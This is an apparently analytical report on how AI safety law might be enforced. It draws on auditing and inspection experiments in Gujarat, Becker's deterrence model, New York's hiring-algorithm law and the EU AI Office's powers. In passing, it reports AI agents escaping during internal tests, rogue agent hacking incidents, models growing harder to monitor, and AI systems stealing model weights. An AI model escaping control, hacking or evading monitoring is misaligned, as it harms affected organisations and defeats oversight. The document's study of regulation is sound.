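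### Rules and deals

A law can also apply differently to different firms. For its *Doing Business* reports, the World Bank asked lawyers, judges and notaries in 189 countries what the law required of companies and, for example, how long it should take to get a construction permit (LIRNEasia, *How Business is Done in the Developing World*, 2015). Kar, Pritchett and colleagues point out in *Doing business in a deals world* that this approach assumes that firms follow the official procedures and that officials make the required checks before giving approval.

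Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the World Bank's *Doing Business* measures of official rules with its surveys of firms. In an earlier paper on Africa, *Deals versus Rules*, Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010) had found that the *Doing Business* measures were virtually uncorrelated with what firms experienced. Firms in the same country, nominally under the same policy, reported treatment that varied more than the national averages did. Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues concluded that many firms faced "deals", meaning treatment specific to one firm, which the firm could influence through bribes or political connections.

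Firms' experience differed more from the official rules where those rules were more burdensome. Heavy procedures gave officials and firms more to bargain over, and firms that escaped the official costs still paid to avoid them. Making a rule stricter on paper can therefore make its application less predictable. Some of the variation between firms may be justified, since a chemical works should wait longer for a permit than a shop. But treatment was more consistent in countries with more capable institutions, as one would expect if weak enforcement was part of the problem.

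### Contracts and limits on the state

*Unbundling Institutions* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2003) gives a reason to doubt that a developing country should start by getting its courts to enforce contracts. It distinguishes property rights institutions, which protect people from having their property seized by the government or powerful elites, from contracting institutions, which help private parties hold each other to their agreements.

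Countries with good property rights institutions often have good contracting institutions too, so Acemoglu and Johnson used colonial history to separate the two. The death rate among European settlers and the density of the local population before colonisation influenced how Europeans colonised a place, and both predicted how well its property rights institutions worked much later. Which country had colonised it predicted the quality of its contracting institutions.

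Property rights institutions had a large effect on long-run growth, investment and financial development, while contracting institutions seemed to affect only the form of finance. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that people can often work around weak contract enforcement. For example, a supplier who distrusts the courts can demand payment in advance. But nobody can negotiate similar protection against a government free to take the whole business. In *Further Unbundling Institutions*, Braunfels (2016) added political institutions, which hold rulers to account, to the comparison. He found that they strongly affected incomes in former colonies, and found no evidence that contracting institutions helped.

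### Do better institutions cause better results?

In all these comparisons between countries, causation may run the other way. Rich countries can afford good judges and inspectors, so wealth may produce enforcement. Berkowitz and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because income in 1994 can't have caused a country to import its law a century earlier. Their unreceptive countries may still have differed from the others in ways that affected both law and income. The insider-trading result has a similar weakness. A regulator may bring its first case just when it gets more staff or when the government is making other stock market reforms, and investors may be reacting to those changes.

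The measures are also doubtful. People who rate a country's courts may give them high marks because the country is prosperous. Berkowitz and colleagues still found the transplant effect when they repeated their analysis with a second set of ratings, but both sets could share this bias.

*Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), by Edward Glaeser and three co-authors, is the best-known version of these criticisms. They argued that the usual ratings record a government's recent choices, whereas institutions are supposed to be lasting limits on what it can do. A dictator who leaves property alone may score well although nothing prevents him from seizing it tomorrow. They also argued that European settlers brought education as well as institutions, so settlers' death rates can't be used to tell which of the two made a colony rich. Acemoglu, Francisco Gallego and James Robinson replied in 2014 that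 the effect of education shrank a great deal when they used historical differences in education and accounted for institutions, while the effect of institutions held up.

The reply makes it less likely that education explains everything, but it does not address the complaint about ratings. It also concerns national income, which is only distantly related to whether a particular company obeys a particular rule. Experiments on individual firms are much better evidence on that question.

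### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had severe pollution despite strict pollution standards. From 1996, a court order required many of its dirtiest plants to have an environmental audit each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and letting the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

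For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to change the system for about half of 473 plants, picked at random, in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

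Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked plants that had kept the old system. For particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit. The engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' readings were suspiciously often just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
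|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
| **Reformed system** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors.

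The plants then polluted less, mainly by releasing cleaner waste water. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and most of them were still over the limit.

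Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by the board's penalties, the harshest of which it reserved for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. Closure notices and power cuts made up more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than half. Suppose, for illustration, that honest audits raise the chance of the board learning a plant's true emissions from 20% to 70%, and that once it knows, the chance of a harsh penalty is 70% for a plant far over the limit and at most 10% for a plant slightly over. Honest audits would then raise the overall chance of a harsh penalty from 14% to 49% for the first plant, but only from 2% to 7% at most for the second, which may not be enough to justify buying new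 equipment.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonuses had some effect of their own. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

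### The inspection experiment in Gujarat

Meanwhile, the same researchers and the pollution board tested a more obvious remedy. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, but compliance improved only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

The likely reason is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the board chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the board chose. The board rarely imposed harsh penalties on plants other than extreme violators, so most plants had little more to fear from being inspected twice as often.

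Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the board chose its targets and how plants responded, and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In the model, inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The board was still poorly informed about which plants were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

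Random selection worked well for auditors because it removed their reason to please the plants. It worked badly for inspections, where the board's inspectors had useful knowledge about where to look and could not use it.

### Which findings apply to AI developers

Some of these findings depend on the state being weak. A frontier developer in California is unlikely to bribe a permit officer or wait years for a magistrate, so the findings from Africa and the Solomon Islands probably exaggerate the gap between law on paper and law in practice that it would face. But a state that is capable in general can still lack enforcement capacity in a particular field, meaning the staff, expertise, information, legal powers and political backing with which an authority can find and punish violations. California's courts have long experience with contracts and car accidents but almost none with judging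 whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, is new. Pritchett and colleagues warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving a young organisation tasks beyond its ability. An AI regulator in that position might settle for checking that each developer has filed the right documents.

Mimicry can also happen in strong states, wherever outsiders can see an organisation's form more easily than its function, as they can with safety frameworks. The spread of these frameworks after Anthropic published the first is equally consistent with mimicry and with companies sincerely learning from Anthropic. Telling the two apart requires checking whether testing and security changed after a company adopted its framework. The same question arises in research on symbolic compliance, where companies adopt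 policies and create offices that look like obedience but change little of what they do.

The transplant effect gives some reason for optimism about SB 53. California based the law partly on frameworks that developers had already written, so their staff understood its concepts from the start. In Berkowitz and colleagues' terms, this makes the developers receptive. A familiar law is easier to use, though it may require little that is new. If a country with no frontier developers and few specialists copied SB 53 word for word, its position would be more like Colombia's.

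The insider-trading studies covered both rich and poor countries, and they suggest that the first successful penalty under SB 53 could change developers' behaviour more than the law's passage did. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a compliance framework without waiting for a penalty, but these documents don't show that the companies' behaviour changed.

Strong states can also make deals when they have only a few firms to regulate. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general is an example. Unlike a bribe, it is public and a court can enforce it. But it does not bind rival developers, and another company might get different terms from another attorney general.

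*Unbundling Institutions* applies to AI less directly, because it is about growth. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right that people can work around weak contract enforcement, this helps only those who have a contract. A large customer can refuse to pay a developer until it has seen test results, but a hospital whose computers are damaged by an escaped AI agent may never have dealt with the developer. Their finding about property rights is also a reason for caution about enforcement capacity, because a government strong enough to halt an unsafe model could use the same power against a developer it disliked for political reasons. A regulator's powers therefore need limits that courts can enforce.

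The findings about auditors carry over best to AI because they depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, a problem not confined to India. The audited company hired the auditor directly in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. They also cite research on an American credit-rating agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it, so their arrangement has the features that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat.

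Copying the reform for AI would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while there are about a dozen frontier developers and few organisations able to evaluate them. It takes time to learn how a developer works, so an evaluator might need to stay for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors. Having few evaluators could help because each has a more valuable reputation to protect, although Duflo and colleagues note that this incentive has not kept American audits reliable. Repeat checks would also be harder, because two competent teams might honestly disagree about what a model can do, whereas two engineers measuring dust from the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar readings. Even so, a government or an industry fund could pay evaluators from a common pool, assign them to developers, and have a second team repeat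 a sample of their tests.

The inspection experiment also applies to AI developers, but in a different way. There are so few developers that a regulator could visit all of them, but it would still have to guess where to look inside each company, for example at an unreleased model, the security of the weights or a suspicious test result. The developer knows far more than the regulator about where to look. Random checks alone would probably miss the worst problems, as they did in Gujarat, so the regulator would also need incident reports and information from staff to guide its inspections.

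Honest information reduced pollution in Gujarat because the pollution board was already willing to cut off a plant's electricity. METR's reviews have given the public some honest information about Anthropic, but METR can't impose a penalty. The Gujarat results give little reason to expect that independent auditors would make AI developers behave more safely if no authority acted on their findings.

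## Regulators: detection, penalties and staff

A regulator needs both the power to punish violations and some way of finding them. Gujarat's pollution board could cut off a plant's electricity, but it often didn't know which plants were the worst polluters. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) built the standard economic theory of law-breaking on the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. He assumed that people decide whether to break a law much as they make other economic choices, by comparing the gain with the expected loss.

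### When breaking a rule pays

In this model, a company obeys a rule when *S*, the money it would save by breaking it, is less than the expected penalty, which is again the chance of punishment times its size:

*S* < *p* × *F*

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $30 billion, and a safeguard would cost it $50 million by delaying a model's release. SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million. The European Commission can usually fine a large AI developer up to 3% of its annual revenue, which here would be $900 million.

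| Chance of punishment | Expected penalty with a $1 million fine | Expected penalty with a $900 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $9 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $45 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $90 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $450 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $900 million |

With the $1 million fine, the developer saves money by skipping the safeguard even if it is certain to be caught. The state would have to prove more than 50 separate violations to change that. With the $900 million fine, the developer saves money by complying if the chance of punishment is above 50/900, or about 5.6%.

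But $900 million is the maximum fine, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the developer expects a fine of $90 million, the safeguard is worth its cost only if the chance of punishment is above 56%.

Other penalties can cost more than the fine. If a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from Europe, an order to withdraw all its models there for a month would cost it $500 million. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than big fines in the first year of European enforcement. He thinks having to stop using a system until it is shown to comply could hurt a company more than a single fine.

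### Why larger fines can't replace detection

In the simplest version of the model, only the product of *p* and *F* matters. A 5% chance of a $900 million fine and a 90% chance of a $50 million fine both come to $45 million. Becker pointed out that, because inspectors cost money and raising the fine set by law costs almost nothing, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly. He counted the cost of enforcement as a loss to society alongside the harm from crime, so the best policy tolerates some crime, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

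A policy of rare and enormous fines would work badly on AI developers. If the chance of punishment were 1%, only a fine of more than $5 billion would justify the $50 million safeguard, and a smaller developer could not pay it. Officials and judges may also refuse to ruin a company over a modest violation, so raising the fine *F* can lower the probability of punishment *p*. European law requires fines to be proportionate, so a court could reduce a very high fine that the Commission had set to make up for poor detection.

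Delay is another problem. A developer pays for a safeguard now, but a fine for skipping it may arrive years later, when the manager responsible has moved to another company.

Developers also have to guess *p*, mainly by watching what happens to one another. Suppose a dozen developers all break a rule, and the regulator has an independent 5% chance of catching each one in a year. The chance that it catches none of them is 0.95¹², or about 54%. After such a year, each developer might reasonably conclude that nobody enforces the rule. Developers would learn more about *p* if penalties were smaller and more frequent.

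The strongest reason to prefer detection for frontier AI is that it can come before the harm. A regulator that discovers weak security around a model's weights can make the developer fix it, whereas even a huge fine after the weights are stolen won't get them back.

### Evidence from factories and workplaces

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The study looked at how each group changed over time, according to the US Department of Labor's summary.

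Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales, and no damage to firms' credit ratings or survival.

Because the state picked workplaces at random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors choosing places that were about to improve anyway. But inspectors may also point out hazards that the employer hadn't noticed, and the study can't separate the effect of this help from the effect of fearing a fine. The result is more encouraging than the one from Gujarat, where extra random inspections hardly improved compliance, perhaps because a missing machine guard is cheaper to fix than a polluting boiler.

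An inspection may also affect companies that the inspector never visits. A 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, by Matthew Johnson, who also worked on the California study, distinguishes specific from general deterrence. Specific deterrence is the effect on the company that the authorities punish or publicise, and general deterrence is the effect on others that want to avoid the same treatment.

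The published version, Johnson (2020), *Regulation by Shaming*, measured general deterrence. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about violators. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, it did this for fines of at least $40,000 and sent the releases to local media and trade publications. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would normally get a press release, so Johnson could compare what happened around workplaces on either side of the cutoff.

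After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's safety violations, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single release did. Johnson found evidence that employers acted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. He told the American Economic Association that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect.

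AI developers depend heavily on engineers who could easily work elsewhere, so publicity might affect them at least as much as it affected factories. But the press already covers frontier developers closely, so an announcement would add less than it did in a town where nobody had heard about the local factory's violations.

Johnson's result also does not show that publicity works without fines, because every press release was about a company that OSHA had fined heavily. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution and detected no effect of non-monetary sanctions on compliance. They found that an additional fine raised compliance much more than an additional inspection did. The two studies are consistent if companies pay attention to news of a fine because they might be fined next.

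*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed many such studies and found that enforcement significantly reduced pollution as well as violations. The drop in pollution matters because a company can sometimes reduce its violations by improving only its paperwork. A later review by James Alm and Shimshack, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, agreed that inspections and sanctions deter polluters, but concluded that deterrence has limits and can't explain everything companies do.

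### A law that the city could not detect anyone breaking

New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, is an example of weak detection. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

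Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report were breaking the law, because the law covers only software that plays a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or has decided that the law does not apply.

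The city's own enforcers did little better. The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reported that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Few applicants know that software rejected them, so few have reason to complain. Staff misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

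Both documents describe the law's early years, and the city may have improved its enforcement since. But the department's carelessness is only part of the problem, because companies decide whether the rule covers them and the people it protects can't see when someone breaks it. Frontier developers likewise judge whether their own models have reached a dangerous threshold, and the public can't see what happens inside their test environments.

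### What the AI Office can do

The EU has given its regulator much stronger tools for gathering information. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, large-scale hacking and loss of human control. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

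Many developers comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask non-signatories for more information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

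According to the European Commission's page on its enforcement powers, the AI Office normally starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only when these are not enough.

**Information requests.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the safety documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must say why it wants the information and set a deadline.

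**Model evaluations.** If those answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to test the model itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the model's weights, access to the computers the model runs on, and the same access that employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the developer can't adjust the model to pass the test.

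When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would be an obvious problem under this rule.

**Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores these requests. A provider can instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The OpenAI memorandum in California similarly made a developer's promises enforceable.

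Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a provider breaks the safety rules, refuses to hand over documents or gives misleading answers. This is sensible because a much smaller fine for hiding evidence would give a developer with something serious to hide an incentive to refuse to answer.

Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Investigative steps such as an information request restart that period, although the total can't normally exceed ten years.

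Because a case can take a long time, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. A developer about to release a model may fear such an order more than a fine several years away.

### How the AI Office finds out

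These powers are useful only if the AI Office knows when to use them. Staff and contractors can report violations and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on another firm's model can complain about that firm. According to Help Net Security, the separate complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of model providers, so an ordinary user who suspects that a frontier model is unsafe has no equivalent way to report it. Warnings from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can also lead to an evaluation.

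Regulators' most important source of information about incidents so far has been the developers. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the summer's hacking incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Self-reporting gives a regulator information it could hardly get otherwise, but a developer that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason to report fewer. The developer will still report if the regulator is likely to discover concealment and penalise it more heavily than the incident itself, so self-reporting also depends on detection.

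### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so the 29 August date given by the legal site Mondaq is probably too late.

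The European Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. The other was about safety and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, says the Commission asked, among other things, how developers prevented people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. The Commission did not send safety requests to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

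AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission would not name the companies it had questioned. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to the German-language report *KI-Angriffe*.

By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

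In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The cases may depend on the difficult legal question of whether the AI Act's research exemptions cover the escapes, which happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemptions protect the developers, the Act would not cover some of their riskiest activities.

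The Commission has therefore taken only the first enforcement step. It is too early to say that this has changed developers' conduct, particularly since OpenAI had tightened its monitoring before the Commission sent its first request. The requests do oblige companies to describe their practices in writing, and companies can be fined for misleading answers.

Enforcement against AI developers may follow the pattern of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but imposed no fines in the first year. He believes the platforms took the law more seriously once the investigations began. If he is right, formal proceedings could influence AI developers well before any fine does. However, the Commission had more experienced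 staff for the Digital Services Act.

### Too few people

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported 40 working on AI safety.

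With about a dozen frontier developers, 38 people is roughly three per developer. Those three would have to read risk assessments, test models that may change every few months, follow up incidents and prepare a case that could hold up in court against a very rich company's lawyers. They also have other duties. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the whole office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

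Three people could still achieve a good deal if they focused on the right developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The inspection experiment in Gujarat supports that advice. But the office needs reliable information to choose well, and Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results.

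National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, including the rules for AI systems in areas such as hiring. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, and many missed the deadline. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the EU has since postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, which gives the late countries more time. The delays matter less for frontier models because the AI Office supervises their developers directly. Christoph thinks this direct supervision is an advantage over the EU's privacy law, where enforcement has been slow and uneven because authorities in 27 countries share the work.

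### Evaluators inside the labs

One way to improve detection is to place evaluators inside frontier labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would do this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Under it, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

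In Becker's terms, the evaluators would raise *p*, most of all for conduct that outsiders find hardest to see. An evaluator working in the building may notice that engineers have switched off a monitoring system, or that an unreleased model is helping to train its successor. An information request would reveal either only if an official thought to ask and the company answered honestly. The power to block training would raise *F*, because a developer could lose months of work.

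Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to take in embedded evaluators, but they choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement. A law could change both. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may also start to see things as the company does, or hope to work there. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce this risk, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful. Paying them from a common fund, like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors, would also help.

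### The costs of strong enforcement

Regulators make mistakes, and these can weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. Suppose the developer in the earlier example faces a 7% chance of a $900 million fine if it skips the safeguard. The expected penalty is $63 million, which is more than the $50 million that the safeguard costs. But suppose the regulator's tests are poor, and a developer that has the safeguard still faces a 2% chance of a mistaken fine, worth $18 million. The developer then reduces its expected penalty by only $45 million when it complies, so it does better by skipping the safeguard. What deters it is the difference between the two chances:

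(7% − 2%) × $900 million = $45 million

The risk of error is therefore a reason to fund good evaluations before raising fines. It is also a reason for the hearings and appeals in the AI Act, even though they slow enforcement.

Strong powers can also keep useful products from people. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds, and the European Commission had to work out how this affected European users, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Whatever the order's merits, people who had come to rely on the models were among those it harmed. The California inspections caused no detectable economic harm, but that finding may not apply to a suspension order, because a factory can keep running during an inspection.

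A regulator can also come to serve the companies it supervises, which economists call capture. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for developers, used to, or would like to. A regulator that depends on friendly talks with developers for its information may hesitate to fine them. Rules can also favour established companies, because a large developer can afford compliance staff and a small rival perhaps can't. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" in this second sense. Amodei's company might gain from such rules. That is a good reason to examine who would have to comply, but it doesn't show whether the evaluators would find dangerous practices.

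Regulators may also hold back because they fear the wider consequences of enforcement. Shimshack and Ward (2002) cite research finding that regulators took fewer actions against American steel mills that were more likely to close. The regulators may have wanted to protect jobs, but this gave the weakest mills the least reason to fear enforcement. With AI developers, governments are more likely to worry about losing a technological race or offending an ally.

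Europe has to consider retaliation from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Bloomberg reported that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase these tensions. If the Commission responds by delaying cases or settling for small fines, *p* and *F* both fall, even though the AI Act itself has not changed. Developers will adjust their estimates of both as they follow the news.

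## How companies turn legal duties into internal programmes

A company is made up of executives, lawyers and engineers, and few of the engineers read the statute. They follow internal rules written by colleagues, so a law changes their work only if those rules carry out its purpose. Becker's model leaves out this step because it treats a company as a single person who weighs a cost against an expected penalty.

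### From a vague law to a compliance office

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how employers responded to civil rights law, and summarised her findings in *Working Law* (2016). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but gives them little guidance on how to comply.

A personnel manager who wants to know whether the company is obeying such a law asks a lawyer. The lawyer can't be sure either, and recommends steps that would look good in court. The company appoints an equal opportunity officer, writes a policy against harassment, sets up a complaints procedure and trains its staff. Managers at other companies hear about these measures from their own lawyers or at conferences, and copy them. Eventually a company without these measures looks careless, even if nobody has checked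 whether they reduce discrimination.

Edelman called such offices and procedures symbolic structures, because they signal that an employer takes the law seriously. A symbolic structure can still work. One company's complaints officer may investigate a harasser and get him dismissed, while another's treats the same complaint as a personality clash and sends both people on a communication course. Both companies may have the same written policies, but the second company's compliance is only symbolic.

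*Let's Talk* (2019), an essay applying Edelman's ideas to financial regulation, names three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for companies. All three are present in frontier AI. The laws are new and leave a lot to the developer's judgement, nobody can count the disasters that a safety framework has prevented, and developers pay lawyers and consultants to tell them what the rules mean.

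### When judges accept the procedures as proof

Judges also have to decide what a vague law requires, and employers' lawyers show them the policies and procedures that companies have created. If judges accept these as compliance, the companies have helped to decide what the law requires of them. Edelman called this legal endogeneity.

*When Organizations Rule*, which Edelman and four colleagues published in 2011, tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. The researchers looked for judges who inferred that an employer had not discriminated simply because it had something like a grievance procedure, without asking whether the procedure worked. Such deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the person suing had little power and when the judge had to rule on something about the employer that was hard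 to observe directly.

The study shows how judges justified their decisions, but it doesn't measure how much discrimination occurred. Some of the employers who benefited may have had good procedures, and most disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion. Still, judges can't distinguish good procedures from bad ones if they never ask whether the procedures work.

The US Supreme Court gave employers a strong reason to adopt such procedures in 1998. It ruled that an employer can avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment of an employee if the employer did not know about it and the employee was not sacked or otherwise penalised. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure or otherwise avoid the harm. The Court did not rule that having a policy was always enough, but some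 lower courts treated it as enough, according to Krawiec's 2003 law article *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*.

In one of Krawiec's examples, a Tennessee state agency won because it had a policy, a complaints procedure that the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. In another, an employee of the supermarket chain Publix complained informally to three managers about harassment, but the court held that the company did not know about it because the employee had not used the channels named in its policy.

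Giving companies some credit for their procedures is reasonable, since they would otherwise have less reason to create them. But if every AI developer has a safety framework, a judge who can't assess a model's safeguards may mistake the framework for proof of reasonable care.

### Cosmetic compliance

Krawiec argued that American law had made this temptation much worse by rewarding internal compliance programmes in many fields, from employment to securities and environmental law. Federal sentencing guidelines, for example, allow a smaller fine for a convicted company that had an "effective" programme. Under the guidelines, failing to prevent the crime does not in itself prove that the programme was ineffective. This is fair, because even a good programme will miss some offences. But it means that a court needs other evidence to recognise a bad one, and codes and training records are the easiest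 evidence for a company to produce.

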